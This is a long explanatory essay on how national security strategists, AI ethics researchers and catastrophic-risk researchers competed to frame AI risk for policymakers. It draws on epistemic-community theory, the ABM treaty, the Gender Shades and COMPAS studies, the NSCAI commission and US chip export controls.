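# How three expert communities competed to define AI risk in policy

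## What is an epistemic community, and how can one shape policy?

AI policy is the set of laws, executive orders, standards and agreements through which governments try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Few of the officials who write it are specialists in the technology, so they depend on others to tell them what could go wrong. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, three groups of experts have competed to advise them, and each describes a different danger.

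National security strategists treat AI mainly as a matter of state power, rivalry with China and threats from adversaries. They want their governments to hold a technological lead and deny rivals the means of catching up. AI ethics researchers study harms that deployed systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance. They want enforceable rights and limits on how companies and agencies use these systems. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry that advanced AI will help someone kill on a mass scale, or that people will lose the ability to correct or stop it. They want governments to test and constrain the most capable models. These labels describe arguments more accurately than they describe people, since someone who studies whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen belongs to two of the groups.

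Each group offers officials a frame, which is a way of describing a problem that also implies its cause, victims and remedy. If the problem is a biased hiring tool, the victim is a rejected applicant and the remedy is probably an audit. To an official who sees the problem as a race with China, the same audit looks like a delay. Officials who adopt a frame therefore settle much of the policy before anyone drafts it. Political scientists were studying this kind of influence long before the current AI debate, and their main tool for it is the idea of an epistemic community ("epistemic" means "to do with knowledge").

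### The definition

The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" who also have an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists. They share four things:

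1. Values: principled beliefs that give the members a reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs: an account of what produces the problem, and so of which policies would lead to which results.
3. Tests of validity: criteria, set inside the community, for weighing evidence in their field.
4. A common policy aim: a set of problems to which they apply their skills, in the belief that human welfare will improve as a result.

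Economists as a whole do not meet this definition, because a profession can share methods without sharing values, though Keynesian economists might. A group can meet the definition even if its members are wrong. Haas was interested in political influence, and a community with a false causal story can still have a lot of it. This matters for AI because much of the argument concerns events that have not happened yet.

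An epistemic community differs from an interest group, an advocacy coalition and an epistemic culture. An interest group unites people who want the same outcome, and it will keep lobbying after its factual premises prove wrong, whereas Haas expected an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate in that case. An advocacy coalition, a term from the political scientist Paul Sabatier, is a broader alliance of officials, lobbyists, journalists and researchers who share policy beliefs and act together for years. Its members need not be experts. An epistemic culture, a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, is the set of practices by which a scientific field produces and checks its knowledge, whether or not its members want anything from government.

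The special issue's study of whaling policy illustrates the first of these distinctions. Cetologists, the scientists who study whales, formed the epistemic community; the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group, and the environmentalists were an issue-based lobby. In the dispute over the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists who worked for a corporation held to their scientific beliefs even though these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. Such cases are valuable because an expert's beliefs and an employer's interests usually support the same position, and an observer then cannot tell which of them explains the expert's view.

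### From uncertainty to institutions

An epistemic community's influence starts with officials who do not know what to do. Haas pointed to the growth of the technical state, from about 850 ministries in 70 independent countries around 1950 to 2,500 in 140 countries by 1975. Those ministries took on subjects, including monetary policy and pollution, in which nobody can fully estimate the many consequences of a choice. Officials need someone to explain a process, such as what a chemical does in the stratosphere and what will follow if factories keep making it. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions do not help much with such questions.

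Policymakers often do not realise that they need an expert explanation until a crisis forces them to look for one. The shock also weakens the usual political influences on their decisions. Leaders find it hard to identify their allies or tell which course would serve their own careers, and established procedures may stop working, so advice carries unusual weight. Experts can also cause a shock, when a scientific finding reaches the news and the public starts asking what the government intends to do.

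The experts then interpret the issue for officials, explaining what causes what, how one issue connects to another, and who would gain or lose from a given measure. This may change officials' minds about what their own interests are. The experts also narrow the options by explaining why some would fail. Haas quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider here: "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." Organisations usually settle for the first policy they find that is good enough, so whoever lists the options has a large say in which one they choose.

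In the last step, which makes the influence durable, some of the experts take posts in regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where their way of seeing the problem becomes routine. Colleagues abroad may do the same in their own governments, so several states end up with compatible goals. A group established this way tends to stay until a new crisis discredits its advice.

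Haas acknowledged that officials sometimes consult experts for self-serving reasons. They may want a justification for a decision they have already made, or someone to blame if it goes badly. They may also ask for statistics to delay a decision until it is somebody else's problem. He added that experts recruited for political cover can still pull a policy toward goals the officials never had in mind. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. If experts can matter whether or not officials are open to persuasion, their presence alone is not evidence of influence, and the evidence has to come from what changed.

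### Arms control experts and the 1972 missile treaty

The special issue's article on nuclear weapons, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), argues that a group of American experts came up with the idea behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. The case has become a favourite among people who hope to do something similar for AI. A post linking to the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, recommended it to readers as the story of a community "in many ways similar to" their own.

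In the 1950s some American strategists thought that the United States could fight and win a nuclear war, while peace campaigners wanted to abolish the weapons. The arms controllers stood between them. They included physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories, and economists and mathematicians from RAND, a research institute funded by the Air Force. They worried most about vulnerability, because a country that could lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early. At RAND, Albert Wohlstetter studied how exposed American bombers, and later missiles, were to attack.

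The arms controllers then applied the same reasoning to the enemy. If vulnerability made Americans trigger-happy, it would do the same to the Soviets, which was dangerous for everyone. So the United States should want Soviet retaliatory forces to survive. It should also refrain from shielding its own cities, since a shield would remove the Soviet ability to retaliate just as surely as an attack on the missiles would. Most senior officers found this "odd", according to a historian whom Adler quoted. The case is a good one because an idea so far from military common sense is easier to trace back to the people who held it.

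After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of a government study of how the country might survive a nuclear war, and the study convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control. An enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out the next year and went into a second printing, which was unheard of for such a specialised work.

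Wiesner then became President Kennedy's science adviser. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 26 September 1961, eight months after Kennedy took office. The former diplomat Goodby recounts that the administration had asked for it. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to describe the arms race in the experts' terms, as an "action-reaction phenomenon" in which each side's new weapons provoked the other's.

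In November 1964 the Soviets paraded what looked like a missile defence system, and the United States had to decide whether to build its own. The Johnson administration planned a light system with fifteen sites in the continental United States and one each in Hawaii and Alaska. So many scientists testified and wrote against it that the strategist Herman Kahn, who supported missile defence, complained that about ninety percent of those who normally spoke in public were opponents. President Nixon's revised plan put the defences mainly around missile silos. This fit the arms controllers' reasoning better, because it protected the means of retaliation and left the cities undefended, but the plan still survived the Senate by only one vote in August 1969.

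Meanwhile, American arms controllers were taking their argument to the Soviets. RAND analysts who read Soviet military writing in the early 1960s found no interest in the American approach, and another observer noticed a change only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which roughly fits the theory of shocks. In early 1964 two Americans presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met privately. A Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965. Eight years after the Pugwash paper, the two governments signed a treaty that left their own populations exposed to retaliation, much as the arms controllers had recommended.

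On the American side, there is a strong case that the experts shaped the treaty's content, since a ban on defending one's own cities makes little sense without their theory. The case that they influenced the decision to sign is weaker. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes the Nixon administration as pursuing disarmament, stability and advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time. Stability was the arms controllers' aim, but a president who wanted only advantage might have signed too.

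The doubts are greater on the Soviet side, and Adler listed the reasons in a footnote. Soviet leaders saw that the Americans were well ahead in technology. They also wanted formal parity with the United States, better relations with the West, and savings to spend on the civilian economy. A government that expects to lose a race in missile defence has good reason to end it, whether or not anyone in Moscow has been persuaded that defences are destabilising.

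A more recent challenge concerns the experts themselves. Interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), the historian Benjamin Wilson pointed out that the arms controllers worked hard to argue that disarmament was utopian. They said that no one could verify it and that the first country to rearm would gain a dangerous advantage. Wilson noted that this conclusion was very convenient for the military research organisations they represented. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does suggest that officials listened to these experts, out of all the scientists who had ideas about the bomb, because their advice left the weapons laboratories in business.

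The arms controllers' influence lasted about thirty years. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, describes how Congress folded the arms control agency into the State Department in 1999 and President George W. Bush then abandoned the treaty to build a limited missile defence. By then officials had begun to fear North Korean missiles, a threat that the arms controllers' theory of two evenly matched superpowers did not readily address.

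### When experts are likely to matter

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized researchers for applying the concept too narrowly, mostly to groups of scientists and mostly in single case studies. A single case is a poor test of influence because people tend to write about the experts who won. According to Cross, a community is more persuasive when the issue is both uncertain and politically prominent, and when the experts have access to decision-makers and understand them. It also helps if they get involved early, or during a technical phase when politicians are paying less attention. Other advantages are respected quantitative data in the field, goals that fit the norms of existing institutions, and being more credible, united and certain than competing groups.

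AI does not easily meet the last condition, unity among the experts. Haas noted that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the matter and technical merit counts for less. AI fits this description fairly well, since three groups give three accounts of the danger. However, the experts need not agree on everything. Adler found that the arms control community was a collection of factions that shared enough ground to stand together against their rivals. Some of its scientists favoured full disarmament but backed arms control as a stopgap.

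Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied Cross's conditions to AI researchers and judged that they were broadly met. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), covered 2013 to 2019. In that time, researchers put a possible ban on autonomous weapons on the agenda of United Nations talks but did not win one. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI. A group of 52 experts wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and commissioner Margrethe Vestager indicated that European regulation would build on them. Belfield expected the opportunity for influence to narrow, but not close, as the terms of debate hardened and the subject became more partisan.

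Two features of Belfield's study complicate its conclusion. First, it treats as one "AI community" organisations that now sit in different camps, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and the Centre for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping advanced AI under human control. It therefore doesn't settle whether any of the three groups meets Haas's definition on its own. Second, Belfield also attributed the researchers' successes to their being in short supply. When 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract, the company announced within months that it would not renew it. Google may have found the argument convincing, or it may have feared losing engineers it could not easily replace. Influence of the second kind comes from labour power and is not evidence for a theory of expertise.

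This is one version of a general objection to the approach, that influence is hard to separate from interest. Officials can choose advisers who already agree with them, and funders can support research whose conclusions they like. Haas reviewed earlier studies of scientists in American government, which had found their effect on policy equivocal at best, and slight and short-lived where it existed. He accepted that the distribution of power limits what any expert community can do, and claimed only that experts can have some influence within those limits. Only the record of particular decisions can show how much influence experts had in the case of AI, and whether officials and funders simply picked the experts who suited them.

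### What a claim of influence must answer

Haas called the techniques for showing a community's influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members, uses their early publications and testimony to work out what they believed, traces what they did, and then looks for when officials began to act differently. Applying this method to AI policy means answering four questions.

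Who had access is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because the names appear in advisory committee records, witness lists and staff directories. The answer also proves the least about influence, since officials often invite people whose advice they don't intend to follow.

Researchers can trace an expert community's influence through the specific concepts it brought to policy, such as a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A general worry about AI is too vague to trace, but a specific rule has authors and a date, so a researcher can check whether it appeared in the experts' papers before it appeared in government documents.

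A definition, duty or deadline in a law or executive order is better evidence of a group's influence than a speech that borrows its vocabulary, because the speech doesn't commit the politician to anything. The evidence is stronger if an earlier draft lacked the provision. A later government's removal of the provision is also better evidence than a speech.

To judge what would have happened without an epistemic community, Haas recommended comparing countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and the years before its activity with the years during and after it. The comparison is harder for AI than it was for whales or ozone. All three groups were trying to persuade governments in several countries at once, while the technology was changing quickly enough to alarm officials who had never met any of them.

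## What did AI ethics researchers say the risk was?

AI ethics researchers said that most of the harm from AI systems already in use falls on people who were already disadvantaged, and that the people who chose the training data, decided which errors were tolerable and bought the systems are responsible for it. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru took this view when she founded the research institute DAIR in 2021, and she believed the harms were preventable. In DAIR's launch announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she wanted AI "brought back down to earth", because people who think of it as superhuman come to think of it as inevitable and beyond their control.

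AI ethics researchers typically use audits as evidence. The researcher runs a system on test cases, or collects its past outputs, and compares how often it fails for different groups of people. Researchers also use case studies, which examine one agency's use of one system. In 2018 the field's main conference gave a best-paper award to a study of software that helped staff screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers also treat testimony from people affected by a system as evidence, since a defendant or a benefits claimant may know things about it that its designers do not.

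The remedies follow from the idea that somebody made a choice and can be held responsible for it. An impact assessment requires an agency or company to look for unequal effects before it uses a system. Notice tells people that software played a part in a decision about them, which they need to know in order to contest it. A right of appeal lets them have a person review the decision, and civil rights enforcement applies existing discrimination law to the software's owner. Some researchers want to ban certain uses, such as face recognition by police, because greater accuracy would not solve the problem and would make the system more effective for surveillance.

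### The face analysis audit

The field's best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. It first looked at the photograph collections that developers used to test such software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6 percent of one collection, a US government benchmark, and 86.2 percent of another. A product could therefore do well on these collections and still fail often on darker faces.

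So they built their own. They gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they picked because many women sit in their parliaments. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The error rates, in percent, were:

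| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3 percent of the portraits, accounted for at least 61 percent of the errors. Nobody could have learned this from the overall figures. None of the three companies had documented its product's accuracy on a public benchmark.

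Poor photography is unlikely to explain the gap. The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The check is a little weak because only 91 of the South African members had lighter skin.

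The audit tested only how well software guessed a person's sex, which is different from matching a suspect's face to a database. The researchers said that others would have to test whether the gaps appeared in other tasks. They also doubted that skin colour alone caused the gaps, since it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data. The basic finding has held up on other photographs. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) covered products from Amazon and Microsoft and an open-source program, and all three were least accurate on African-American women.

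### The COMPAS dispute

The other founding study came from journalists at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. They examined COMPAS, a commercial tool developed by a company called Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used the scores to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They matched the pretrial scores to later arrests and counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

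Their main comparison covered 7,214 people over two years. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 (45 percent) had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent). Among defendants who did reoffend, 48 percent of white defendants had mistakenly been given a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

Northpointe answered that the tool was unbiased because a higher-risk score meant about the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's own figures supported this, showing that 63 percent of Black and 59 percent of white defendants with such a score went on to reoffend. The company called the unequal errors a natural result of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica replied that Northpointe was taking a judge's view, and that a defendant who was never going to reoffend would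 see it differently.

Both sides' figures were correct, and mathematicians soon showed how that was possible. Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In Group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in Group B, 20 will. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of those it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
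| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 30 | 12 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to get it. If the developer improved the tool for Group A so that it wrongly flagged only 5 of the 50 harmless people there, it would wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless people in each group. But then 30 of the 35 people flagged in Group A would reoffend, which is 86 percent, against 60 percent in Group B. A judge who knew that the label meant a higher chance of reoffending in Group A would have a reason to treat two people with the same label differently because of their group.

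Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the conflict in one equation:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, or the base rate. $PPV$ is the share of flagged people who reoffend, $FNR$ is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and $FPR$ is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. If two groups have the same $PPV$ and $FNR$ but a different $p$, their $FPR$ must differ. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

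Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for numerical scores. They required that a score mean the same thing in each group, that people who reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that the same be true of people who do not reoffend. No method can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. A method can come close only when one of those exceptions nearly holds.

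A developer therefore has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, and cannot make that choice with mathematics alone. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores in the Broward data so that the tool was wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Its predictions then came true for 69 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white ones. Broward County told the reporters that it had changed nothing in response to this research.

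The base rates are open to question. ProPublica counted new arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important mistake in the data on two-year reoffending, which many later studies of fairness have used. Others could find such mistakes because ProPublica had published its data, whereas Northpointe's formula was a trade secret.

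Not all critics of COMPAS wanted to get rid of such tools. Chouldechova wanted better ones, and pointed to a large literature in which statistical predictions tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. Someone who thinks the arrest data are the real problem will probably have less patience for improving the tools.

### Algorithmic discrimination

Both studies contributed to the concept of algorithmic discrimination, which the field took to government. It occurs when an automated system treats people worse, without justification, because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Buolamwini and Gebru already used the phrase in 2018 to describe earlier findings about software that learns the meanings of words from large bodies of text. When researchers asked one such program to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", it answered "homemaker", an association no programmer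 had written into it.

This technical work connects to disparate impact, an older idea in American civil rights law that a rule can discriminate through its effects even if nobody intended it to. Chouldechova showed that if courts jail everyone a risk tool flags and release the rest, people who would not reoffend are jailed more often in the group with the higher false positive rate, in exact proportion to the difference in rates. For COMPAS, the ratio is nearly two to one. The disparity persisted among defendants charged only with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of prior offences, so the seriousness of people's records does not fully explain it.

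The phrase later appeared in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and in Colorado's 2024 AI law. The conflict over how to measure fairness remained, because a law that forbids discrimination without naming a measure leaves a court to decide whether a tool like COMPAS breaks it.

### The institutions, and a departure from Google

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, came first. Its founder, the social scientist danah boyd, joined its board in 2013, according to Data & Society's profile *danah boyd*. AI Now followed at New York University in November 2017, with civil rights lawyers involved from the start. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* describes a partnership with the American Civil Liberties Union, meant to help the researchers understand the communities most affected, and an advisory board that included the head of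 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund.

Buolamwini and Gebru presented their audit in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now called FAccT. The conference grew out of a workshop for machine learning researchers and added lawyers and social scientists. It had 17 papers and expected more than 450 attendees (ACM FAccT, 2018). Much of the early field depended on the companies whose products it examined. The conference listed Google and Facebook Research among its funders (ACM FAccT, 2018), and AI Now's founders worked for such companies, Kate Crawford as a principal researcher at Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker as the leader of a research group at Google.

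Gebru's job at Google ended in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She was co-leading the company's Ethical AI team and had written the paper with the linguist Emily M. Bender and others. Google's research chief, Jeff Dean, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and had ignored too much relevant research, as Fortune (2020) reported. Gebru asked to negotiate a last date of employment after her holiday, but Google cut off her email before she got back. She said Google had fired her, while the company treated her departure as a resignation. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

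Like the corporate scientists in the ozone dispute, Gebru put her name to a conclusion that was awkward for a core Google business. She lost her job in the quarrel that followed, but that doesn't show that the paper was right or that Dean's criticisms of it were insincere.

Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduced an email in which Gebru had already advised colleagues to stop writing internal documents and look for outside pressure. She credited the Congressional Black Caucus, for example, with making technology companies report their diversity figures. A year after leaving Google, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center, and none from technology companies. Others in the field took government jobs at the Federal Trade Commission and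 the White House.

### From biased systems to powerful companies

By 2025 the argument had widened from what a system does to who owns it. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), AI Now's survey of the field, is about the power of AI companies. The people named in the report come from universities and from groups such as the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies to business. The argument widened because a company can respond to an audit by collecting more images of faces and lowering its error rates, and end up with a better product and just as much control over how its customers use it.

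AI Now has taken this case to several levels of government. Its announcements, such as *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026), also cover testimony to a House subcommittee on worker protection and to the Philadelphia city council, remarks at the United Nations, and a panel on using policy to stop the expansion of data centres. In October 2026 it co-hosted an event where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the federal government had abdicated on AI and urged New Yorkers to push back. After the November midterms it sent Congress a statement on a bipartisan jobs and affordability bill. Many voters who will never see a risk score care about electricity, wages and prices. But AI Now is probably the most political of these institutions, and many researchers at FAccT still work on measurement.

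Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and they read the reports that 18 of these had published. The committees emphasized benefits more than risks. They also tended to list risks separately, whereas researchers describe harm as something that a system and its social setting produce together.

### Harms that have not happened yet

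Audits, case studies and testimony can show that a harm is real, but they are bad at showing that one is coming. An audit needs a working system, a case study needs an agency that has used one, and testimony needs someone who has been hurt. Migineishvili and colleagues report this criticism of their own neighbouring field, human-computer interaction, whose researchers have often entered policy debates only once the harm was evident. The criticism matters more as the possible harm gets larger, because people killed in a disaster cannot appeal afterwards.

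AI ethics researchers reply, drawing on legal scholarship, that predicting risks has its own bias. A regulator who asks only how to make a technology safe has already assumed that people will adopt it, and lists of predicted risks tend to leave out whatever is hard to count, including harms to marginalised groups. This is a fair warning about how officials make predictions, but it doesn't show them how to deal with a danger that hasn't harmed anyone yet.

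AI ethics researchers have also tried to anticipate harm. Gebru and Bender were warning about language models two years before the release of ChatGPT, and impact assessments and bans both take effect before anyone is hurt. In each case, researchers reason from a mechanism they have already seen, such as skewed data producing skewed results. This method works well when the next harm resembles the last one, but it is much less useful to an official who has to decide whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. Some researchers answer that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm, which does not help the official decide either.

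## What did national security strategists say the risk was?

National security strategists say the main danger of AI is that a hostile government, usually China's, will get ahead in it or use it against the United States and its allies. Unlike most AI ethics researchers, they are comfortable considering harms that have not happened yet, because military planners spend their careers preparing for possible wars. They also count falling behind as a danger in itself, which the other two groups do not. In their view, if China had far better AI, Americans would be in danger even if every AI system in the United States worked properly and treated everyone fairly.

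This is why strategists can see an audit as a delay. If a mandatory test holds back each new American model by three months, Chinese developers have three months to catch up, unless they have to wait too. This objection doesn't apply to rules that weaken the rival, such as a ban on selling it chips, or rules that protect secrets, such as a duty to guard a model against foreign spies. Strategists often support both kinds, so they don't oppose regulation in general. Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency designates models for their cyber capabilities, is closer to the kind of rule they favor than a bias audit is.

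The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the line as typical of the administration's posture. Whether it is true depends on how bad imperfect alignment turns out to be, which the strategists disagree about.

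### The commission and its successors

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, through the annual defence act. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Congress and the executive branch nominated the 15 commissioners. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report explains that they did not want to hold their advice until the end, so they sent recommendations to the government from 2019 onward. They also supplied draft text for laws and executive orders, which makes their influence much easier to trace than if they had only made speeches. Congress had put some of their recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021 before the final report came out in March 2021.

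Schmidt and Work opened the final report with a letter warning that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" (quoted in ThePrint's *US must win AI game, partner with allies like India*). At the meeting that approved the report, Work dismissed "incremental toggles" to research budgets and called for White House leadership (Defense One, 2021). He also used the phrase "incremental toggles" in his written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that month.

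NSCAI's *The Final Report* summarises recommendations that fill 16 chapters. The commissioners wanted the Defense Department to lay the foundations for using AI throughout the military by 2025, and a new White House body to run a national technology strategy. They also wanted more money for research, more effort to attract skilled people from abroad, and a lead of at least two generations over rivals in making chips. In *AI Commission Calls for Federal Investments in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Research* (2021), the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, applauded the call for $35 billion in additional federal support.

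The commission also covered subjects that concern AI ethics researchers, with one chapter on testing AI systems and another on privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. However, its summary of the second chapter begins with the spread of authoritarian uses of AI abroad and presents the United States as a "beacon of democratic values". An AI ethics researcher defends a wrongly accused person's rights for that person's sake. The commissioners may have cared about that too, but they also had a strategic reason to defend rights, because respect for them distinguishes America from its rival.

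The commission closed in 2021, and Schmidt set up a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, led by the commission's former executive director. The name recalls the Special Studies Project that Nelson Rockefeller and Henry Kissinger ran in the 1950s. Several research institutes work on the same questions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which is linked to the catastrophic-risk researchers through its funding and alumni, specialises in data on China and the chip trade. In February 2026 its analysts reported that Chinese military procurement documents showed a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. RAND, where Wohlstetter once studied the vulnerability of bombers to attack, has examined how AI companies could stop a foreign state from stealing their models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a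 Washington think tank, has written on competition with China and the chance of accidents.

### The argument from chokepoints

The strategists' most consequential idea concerned the machines that make computer chips. The commission set it out in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) and the chapter that goes with it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI runs on chips, and a country with more high-end chips has an "inherent advantage" in using high-performing AI, in the commission's words, which Abdelhady, in *Federal AI Panel Report May Help Guide New Export Controls*, quotes.
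2. Governments cannot keep a rival from getting algorithms, which are widely available and in commercial use. Any controls should therefore aim at hardware.
3. General-purpose chips are a poor target. Sweeping controls on them would damage the American companies that sell them, and could leave the United States less competitive overall.
4. The machines that make the best chips are a good target, because only the United States and a few allies produce them. The most important are photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. China took 29 percent of the world's imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018, and none of the largest manufacturers of it was Chinese.
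5. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all refuse export licences, China will struggle to make cutting-edge chips, or even to repair the machines it already has.

The controls depend on allies, because a single country that keeps selling can undo them. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* says controls should "slow" competitors' efforts to build their own industries. They can only slow a determined competitor, because the chokepoint disappears once that competitor builds its own machine, and the controls give it a strong reason to do so.

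The commission also doubted that the government could run such a policy well. A 2018 law required the Commerce Department to list the emerging technologies that needed controls, but by March 2021 the department had not named any. The commission warned that too little protection would give technology to rivals and too much would stifle innovation, and it thought the departments lacked the technical staff to avoid both.

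### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, the rules also restricted Americans from helping Chinese chipmakers and covered foreign-made products that relied on American technology. Nvidia could no longer ship China its A100 and H100 chips, which developers used to train the most advanced AI models.

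The policy reflects the commission's reasoning about hardware throughout, but the commission's influence was partial. The government had begun to restrict equipment before the final report. Chinese buyers had been unable to get the most advanced lithography machines since 2019, and CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* described existing controls on chipmaking equipment, under which officials still approved most licences. For finished AI chips, the commission had asked only that companies certify that customers would not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to China. The October rule went much further and barred the best chips from all Chinese customers.

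Nvidia soon adapted to the export controls by selling China slightly weaker chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, judged these chips "nearly comparable" for training AI models. It therefore widened the controls in October 2023 to a much larger set of chips and equipment, according to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025). In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and added 140 companies to its trade blacklist, according to Allen and Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025).

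Each of these rules tried to close a gap in the one before. The most ambitious was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, describes it as a framework for controlling the global spread of advanced AI. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Chipmakers and allied governments protested. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported.

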